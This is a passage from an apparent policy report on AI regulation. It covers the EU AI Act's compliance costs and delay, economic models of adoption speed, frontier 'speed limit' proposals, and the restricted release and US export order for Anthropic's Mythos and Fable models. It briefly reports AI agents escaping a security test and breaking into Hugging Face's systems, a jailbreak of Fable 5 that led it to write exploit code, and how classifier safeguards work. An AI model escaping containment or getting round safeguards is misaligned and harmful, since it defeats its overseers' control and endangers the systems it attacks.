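Companies may also delay a product because they do not know what the law will require. Suppose a tool would earn a firm 100,000 before compliance costs. Those costs will be either 20,000 or 120,000, with equal probability, depending on standards that officials have not finished. If the firm launches now and must comply whatever the standards require, it expects to earn 30,000. If it waits and launches only if compliance costs 20,000, it expects to earn 40,000. The firm will therefore wait, unless waiting costs more than 10,000.

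In this case, the firm delays its launch because it can avoid a bad outcome by learning more first, even though the average cost of compliance would not have stopped it from launching. A government could therefore speed up adoption by publishing the standards sooner, without weakening them.

### The European Union's case for trust

The European Union is the largest test of whether strict rules can encourage adoption. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission described a lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use of AI, and proposed rules partly to remedy this. The AI Act followed in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the Act's aims, which include promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

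The Act sets duties according to use. It bans a few practices, requires labels or disclosure for some others, and leaves most AI alone. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Before selling a system, they must assess whether it meets these requirements, and they must monitor it afterwards. Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models.

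For most stand-alone high-risk systems, however, providers may carry out this assessment themselves. They still bear much of the cost of assurance, but their assessments may lack the independence that made the reformed audits in Gujarat credible. If trust depends on who did the testing, the Act may raise trust less than the Commission hoped.

#### Estimates of the cost

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. But a study for the Commission estimated that a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

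The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It also calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring a high-risk system to market. At a 10% profit margin, that would be 40% of a year's profit.

Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the €31 billion figure treated all AI as high-risk. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, which would reduce the figure to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. It would be lower still because some firms already meet many of the requirements.

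This reply largely rebuts the estimate for the whole economy, but not the one for the small business. A firm that sells a high-risk system and has no quality management system still faces a large fixed cost. The €400,000 is 4% of turnover for the firm in the example, and would be 40% for a firm with a tenth of the turnover. All these figures are forecasts made before the Act passed, and its high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone.

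#### Products that arrived late

Europeans have had to wait for some AI products.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived nearly four months after its American launch | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 | Meta withheld them from developers in the EU | Data protection; Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
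| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Reached iPhones about five months after its American launch | Competition |

These cases support Vance's warning in Paris that companies will sometimes withhold a product if a market's rules are too costly or unclear. They are much weaker evidence that safety testing delays products, since no regulator was waiting for test results. Companies also have reason to blame the law for delays that suit them, or to withhold a product to pressure lawmakers.

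Better evidence of the general effect comes from the GDPR, the privacy law that Vance cited. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps had few users, but some of those never released would probably have become popular, and nobody could have known which. A safety law with high fixed costs could have a similar effect on small AI products.

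Regulation does not explain most of the variation in AI use within the EU. According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, though both are subject to the AI Act. Whatever burden the Act imposes, it has not prevented rapid growth in AI use or kept many Danish firms from adopting it.

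#### The postponement

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT explains that companies could not easily prepare because the technical standards, the systems for assessing conformity and the European Commission's guidelines were unfinished. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It presented the delay as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and lighten regulatory burdens.

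The European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* records that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the final law on 29 June and that it took effect on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline. Firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which left them worse off than firms that had gambled on a delay.

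The table combines the new dates given by the law firm VdA and the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
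| Providers must mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The last row supports the National Law Review's warning that companies should not mistake the changes for a broad pause in regulation. The amendments also reduce costs in other ways. The Commission can remove requirements where product law already gives the same protection. Some relief for small companies now extends to slightly larger ones, so a firm does not face the full burden as soon as it grows. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer risks counting as a "safety component", a label that could have made it high-risk.

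One of the savings might slow adoption. The Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who deal with AI had sufficient AI literacy. This duty was relaxed because it burdened small firms in particular, and companies now only have to take measures to support literacy. But lack of knowledge is a barrier to adoption, so the change could defeat its purpose if firms respond by training fewer people.

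The European Union concluded that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected", so critics of the Act can fairly cite the postponement as an admission. But the EU blamed the burden on late standards and late preparations by national authorities, and said it wanted to keep the same level of protection. This explanation fits the example of the firm waiting for standards better than it fits the view that the protections themselves are too burdensome.

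The delay also disadvantages buyers. A bank choosing software to assess loan applicants must wait another 16 months before the law guarantees it the documentation that high-risk systems will need. The delay should make some banks slower to adopt AI if the Commission was right about trust in 2020, and bring more products to market if the critics were right about costs. Researchers may be able to compare the affected uses with others after the duties begin, but at present neither side can cite a measured effect.

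### When slower adoption is the right policy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed when a society should want slower adoption for its own sake, rather than accept it as a drawback of safety measures. They model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology is more productive and improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will cause serious harm.

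The model assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, so each year without a disaster is a reason for more confidence. It also assumes that the harm may be irreversible, meaning that if a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that adopting AI throughout an industry brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 100 in later years. There is a 10% chance that the AI is harmful, in which case everyone will find out at the end of the first year and the industry will try to stop using it. If the industry already depends on AI by then, there is a 50% chance that it cannot stop, in which case it loses 300.

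Adopting at once has an expected value of 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 85. Waiting a year gives up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoids the risk of being stuck. Waiting is worth 90, so the industry should wait. If the chance of being stuck were 10% instead of 50%, adopting at once would be worth 97, so the industry should not wait. An industry that can easily go back should therefore adopt earlier than one that cannot.

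With many industries, this reasoning leads to gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later, as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. In the example, suppose the chance of being stuck is 20%. Adopting at once is worth 94, which is better than waiting. If AI improves so quickly that the later benefit and the possible loss both double, adopting at once is worth 178 and waiting is worth 180. Waiting is now better because the possible loss from being stuck has doubled, while the gain from starting a year early has stayed the same.

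In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly when they do not pay for all the harm they may cause. A single tax on using it helps but is generally not enough, because the potential harm differs between industries. This supports the AI Act's general approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses, although it does not show that the Act's rules are right or that they cover the right uses.

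The assumption about learning needs the most scrutiny, because time alone may not reveal much about a technology that nobody uses. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger if society learns about harms mainly through real use, especially if people can reverse the adoption. The table uses the first version of the example again and adds a trial in a tenth of the industry, assuming the trial would reveal any harm just as reliably.

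| Policy | Value if the risk becomes known anyway | Value if only use reveals the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere at once | 85 | 85 |
| Try it in a tenth of the industry first | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Wait until the risk is known | 90 | 0 |

If only use reveals the risk, an industry that waits for certainty will never adopt the technology. A small trial is the best choice in that case, and nearly as good as waiting if the risk can be learned without use, so it suits a government that does not know which case it faces. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reached a related result for research in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They found that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a firm limit on experiments, gives a regulator the best guaranteed outcome, however the developer learns about its technology. They compare the limit to a regulatory sandbox. On this reasoning, the EU may have made a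 mistake by giving member states another year to set up their sandboxes, since these could have produced evidence while the other duties were on hold.

Small trials can detect only harms that occur on a small scale. They might reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but would be unlikely to reveal that a whole health system could not function without the chatbot. The United Nations panel calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because by the time governments have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it.

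Regulation has come too late before. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz on steam-age industrialists, who argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Boiler explosions remained common into the early 1900s. But each explosion was a local disaster that engineers could study to build a better boiler. The argument for delaying adoption is stronger when the harm would leave no chance to learn from it and improve the technology.

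### Slowing the frontier

Acemoglu and Lensman take the technology's progress as given and model how fast people should start using it. A government could instead leave existing AI alone and slow the development of more powerful systems.

Some risks arise before anyone adopts a model. Torreggiani and colleagues describe how AI agents escaped an internal security test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents were part of an experiment, so rules about what hospitals or banks may buy would not have stopped them.

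That month, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI company employees had asked for tools to slow development if necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in what models can do, while predicting that "progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

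*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control of the pace. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

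The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. It would not by itself stop the company from selling the model during that time, so it is among the measures in this dispute least likely to slow the use of existing AI. The other elements could slow that use, especially since Amodei would let the government block a release as well as a training run.

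Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. In these cases, safety concerns slowed AI development, but the company chose the delays and no regulator imposed them.

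Some critics think the proposed wait is far too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, by about four months, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures the waiting period would provide far less time than that. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, compares the proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic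 is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected from the other side. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models businesses use.

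Fixed costs support Sacks's argument if the law would cover those models. But Amodei proposed legislation for frontier AI, and most custom models are far less capable than frontier models. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to define the law's scope carefully, rather than to reject the law. Exempting every small model would have its own risks, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small open-weight models.

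Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Audits and risk assessments could make it harder for a new company to catch up. Yet a mandatory wait might slow the leader most, since it has the best model to use in its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages showing that Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for these. Even if a rule benefits Anthropic, it can still be worth having.

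Slower development could make it easier to adopt AI safely. Suppose testing a model takes three months and costs 60,000, and a better model replaces it six months after release. Buyers can then use the test result for three months, at 20,000 a month. If each model stayed current for a year, they could use the result for nine months, at about 6,700 a month. Hospitals and small firms would also have longer to train staff and find out what a model does badly before the next one arrived. But they would wait longer for better models, which would be a serious loss for a patient whose illness only the next model could diagnose.

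## When does safety limit who may use a model?

Slower development delays a model for everyone. A developer can also release a model to only some people, and a government can order the developer to do so. In 2026 both happened to the same family of models.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

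Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

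Others soon asked to join. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that three Indian financial technology companies wanted access so they could check their systems for flaws. The European Commission also pressed for access, and IAPP quotes its spokesperson as expecting to get it "if needed" once new enforcement powers began in August. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for two months.

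On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, health care, communications and hardware among the new sectors. Business Today (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only one of these in the Global South, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

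How Anthropic chose partners may explain part of this. It looked for organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours companies whose software is used in many countries, and most such companies are in rich countries. An attack on the electricity company of a country with 20 million people could hardly affect that many, although everyone in the country depends on it.

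A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could buy access to it. On 2 June the company had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Before the launch, Anthropic had outsiders test Fable's safeguards, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

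### The export order

General access to Fable 5 lasted three days. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

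Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* helps reconcile the two reports by noting that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. That rule also applies only to users from certain countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

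An administration official gave a more specific reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had claimed it could jailbreak the model (bypass its safeguards), and the official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

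Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which is from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

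If Anthropic was right, the order took a tool away from defenders, while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere. But the jailbreak might also have been a warning of worse ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The government had to judge that risk as well as the demonstration it had seen.

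It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic received. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. At a congressional hearing in July, the export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter.

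The law may not have allowed the order. Users send Fable 5 questions and get answers, but never receive the model itself. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* points out that the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable 5's answers and so gain some of its abilities. The essay argues that this is a weak basis for treating all access as an export.

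Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on a government list use Mythos 5, reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports more than 100 such organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed in a post quoted in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Users around the world regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine.

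The order affected some defenders more than others. Some early partners, including the American security firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

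The UK's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch either, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first such case for a major model. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. However, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so one missed test does not establish a general policy of excluding the institute. Anthropic had not explained its decision.

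### Who should decide?

Many of the people these decisions excluded had no say in them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that AI had become as essential as electricity, and that others can cut off access to infrastructure they control (Fortune, 2026). An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objected that a foreign government could withdraw access "on a whim, without recourse". Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) had raised similar concerns in April about a private company choosing who could use a powerful model.

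Some American politicians also wanted clearer rules. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence supported the order, what would persuade the government to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

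Anthropic partly agreed with the complaint about its own role. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Project Glasswing. It also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The strongest reason for restricting Mythos Preview is that a general release would have let attackers use it before defenders could repair their systems. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted this argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Setting up a body with an international mandate could have taken years, while Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

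The early results support the case for a head start. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and repairing them. CyberScoop cites a warning from three security organisations that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

A developer that gives defenders a head start must still decide how many to include. Suppose 9,000 flaws need repair. If 50 organisations have access, they repair 1,500 a month and finish in six months. If 200 have access, they repair 3,000 a month and finish in three. Suppose also that each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker into its account. The chance of at least one break-in before the repairs are finished is then about 26% with the small group and 45% with the large one. The larger group finishes sooner but is more likely to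 let an attacker in, so the right size depends on how much damage an intruder could do before the developer noticed.

Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June.

People without access can still benefit from the repairs. When a partner fixes a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the nurse in the rural clinic. But no partner is likely to check a records system that only the clinic's health ministry uses. For the same reason, the Indian payment companies wanted access so they could test their own systems. Updates can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A clinic that updates its computers once a year may therefore be in more danger after a repair is released than before.

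The argument for a head start justifies choosing users by how much they need the model and how safely they can handle it, but not by nationality. An order barring all foreigners excludes a Kenyan hospital and a friendly government's security agency along with the spies it is meant to stop.

### Ways to limit a release

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for unrestricted use has several options short of locking it away permanently.

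| Option | Who gains access | Who can withdraw it | Misuse that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Nobody outside at first, then all customers | The developer or its government | Theft during the delay, and any misuse that nobody has prepared for by the end |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations and people | The developer or its government | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
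| General version with safeguards | Anyone who can pay and connect | The developer or its government | Jailbreaks, harmful requests that look legitimate, and gaps in some languages |
| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Nobody, once copies have spread | Almost any, since users can remove the safeguards |

Delaying a model's release is useful only if someone uses the time. A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test the model and help choose trusted partners for early access. A month is enough to find some dangerous abilities, but not to repair thousands of flaws.

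Vetted access makes better use of a delay in wider release, because defenders can work with the model before attackers can. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work (Anthropic). An application process is fairer than lobbying, but it still favours organisations with staff to complete the paperwork and a reputation that an American company can check. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software may have neither. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes one remedy, a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help these volunteers. OpenAI has also vetted researchers for access, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US asked the company to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6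 to vetted partners.

These options can work together. The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 combined a safeguarded version for the public with a less restricted one for approved defenders. Most users lost little, because they never wanted to search for software flaws. People with a legitimate reason to search for these flaws but no approval lost the most.

### Refusing legitimate users

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of dangerous hacking. If a classifier blocks a request, the user is told and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Defenders and attackers may both ask a model to find weak points in a program, so the classifier often cannot tell them apart.

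Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no figure for this increase.

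Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 95 of them and blocks 1% of legitimate requests, about 10,000. With a wide margin, it stops 99 and blocks 3%, about 30,000. Widening the margin therefore stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 20,000 more legitimate ones, or about 5,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

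If each mistake wastes $2 of somebody's time, the wider margin is worthwhile when the extra harmful requests it blocks would do more than $10,000 of damage each on average. An attack on a hospital could easily do that much damage, while a request to find a trivial flaw would not. A developer should therefore use a wide margin for the most dangerous abilities and a narrow one for routine work. Mistakes also do less harm when the older model answers blocked users, though its answers may be worse.

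Classifiers can make fewer mistakes when harmful requests are easier to recognise. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested safeguards against questions about weapons of mass destruction. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Few people need detailed nerve agent instructions, but programmers look for flaws in their own code every day, so the study's low error rate is a poor guide to what security workers should expect from Fable 5.

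Vetting can correct some of these mistakes by giving approved professionals a version that blocks less. It does not help a student learning about security or a shopkeeper who wants to know whether a website is safe.

### Open weights

During the 19 days without Fable 5, a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have noticed no change. But developers can monitor only closed models, as the United Nations panel noted. They can also fix a closed model's faulty safeguard for all users at once, as Anthropic did in June. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, attackers could have kept the old version.

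How much danger an open-weight model adds depends on what attackers can already do. If Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, another open model with similar abilities would give attackers little new ability. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5 would have given them much more, because Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. A developer could reasonably wait to publish a model until others of similar ability are widely available and defenders have had time to use them. But if the developer misjudges the danger, it cannot take back the weights after publishing them.

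Open models give countries without a leading AI company some security against being cut off, but they are usually weaker tools. A document from the Council of the EU acknowledges that models already available, including open ones, can improve Europe's defences, while the most advanced abilities come mainly from outside Europe.

### Sharing benefits without spreading dangers

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors check that they do not divert material to weapons. *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looks for ways to give developing countries more access to AI and more influence over it while respecting the security concerns of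 the leading AI states. The options it considers range from helping countries build their own models to giving them controlled access to models that others run.

Controlled access can share much of a model's benefit without spreading the model. A health ministry could use an advanced model to read scans or check its software, and the developer could stop anyone who tried to use it for an attack. But this protection works only because the developer can withdraw access, a power that worried Philippe and other European politicians in June. The nuclear bargain has the same weakness, because a country that imports its reactor fuel depends on the supplier.

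Limits on that power could make controlled access more attractive. Suppose a ministry gains 100 a year from an advanced model that a foreign company runs, or 70 from a weaker open-weight model on its own computers. It would lose 200 in a sudden cut-off, because hospitals would have to stop using the system overnight. The ministry should choose the foreign model only if the chance of a cut-off is below 15% a year. If it were guaranteed enough notice to switch to another system, and would then lose only 50, it should accept a chance of up to 60%.

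In this example, a guarantee of notice increases adoption of the better model. It also improves security, because fewer countries have a reason to turn to models that nobody can monitor. Without such guarantees, governments may prefer to invest in their own systems. After the June order, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. According to Techzine, the European Commission and ENISA have since been working on a plan for controlled access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

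No government would promise to give notice in every case, since it might need to stop an attack within hours. A government could instead promise to block only the dangerous ability or the suspected users, and leave everyone else connected. Developers would have to build the means to do this in advance, and Anthropic did not have them in June.

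## Do catastrophic risks and present harms compete for attention?

The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about what attackers might do with the model. Some researchers think governments already give such dangers too much attention and give too little to AI that wrongly denies people loans or misreads their symptoms. If they are right, work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms hinder each other, regardless of how either affects AI adoption.

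### Three positions

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads, including the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who put catastrophe first argue that even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal because nobody can undo it, whereas a court can compensate someone who wrongly lost a benefit.

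Others put present harms first. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quotes the journal's editors as calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that such talk draws attention away from proven harms and suits technology companies. Writing from Tunis, El Louadi (2025) critically re-examined recent predictions of doom in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series* that the debate reflects the priorities of rich countries and plays down harms to people elsewhere. An advantage of this position is that it focuses on people who are already being harmed, whom governments often know how to help.

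The two sides find it hard to settle the matter because the answer can depend on differences in probability too small to measure. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 billion, and spending 1 million on prevention lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The expected saving is 10 million. Spending the same money on checking welfare software would spare 5,000 people a loss of 1,000 each, or 5 million in total, so preventing the catastrophe looks twice as good. But if the probability fell by only 0.004 points, the expected saving would be 4 million and checking the software would come first. These totals also understate the harm to people who depend on welfare, because they are poor and losing 1,000 hurts them more.

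A third group wants one agenda for both kinds of harm, and a large survey of experts gives it some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. They expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Even with practical safeguards, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The five included environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, both of which are usually listed as present harms.

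However, the study's definition of catastrophe was fairly broad. It included any financial loss above $100 billion, about $12 per person on Earth, as well as more than a million deaths, so the experts' answers are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. The answers do show that many specialists do not divide AI's dangers into distant disasters and everyday problems.

### Model risk and deployment risk

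In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, argues that international safety work concentrates on model risk, while many of the harms in Africa come from deployment. A credit-scoring system may exclude market traders because they have no payslips, and a welfare system may offer no way to appeal. These harms could occur even if the underlying model passed every test for bioweapons and deception.

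Orembo also argues that many safety measures depend on institutions that some countries lack. If a developer publishes its error rates, a journalist may report them, a regulator may investigate and a victim may sue. Where the press, regulators and courts are weak, the same disclosure may change nothing. Better tests would therefore solve only part of the problem.

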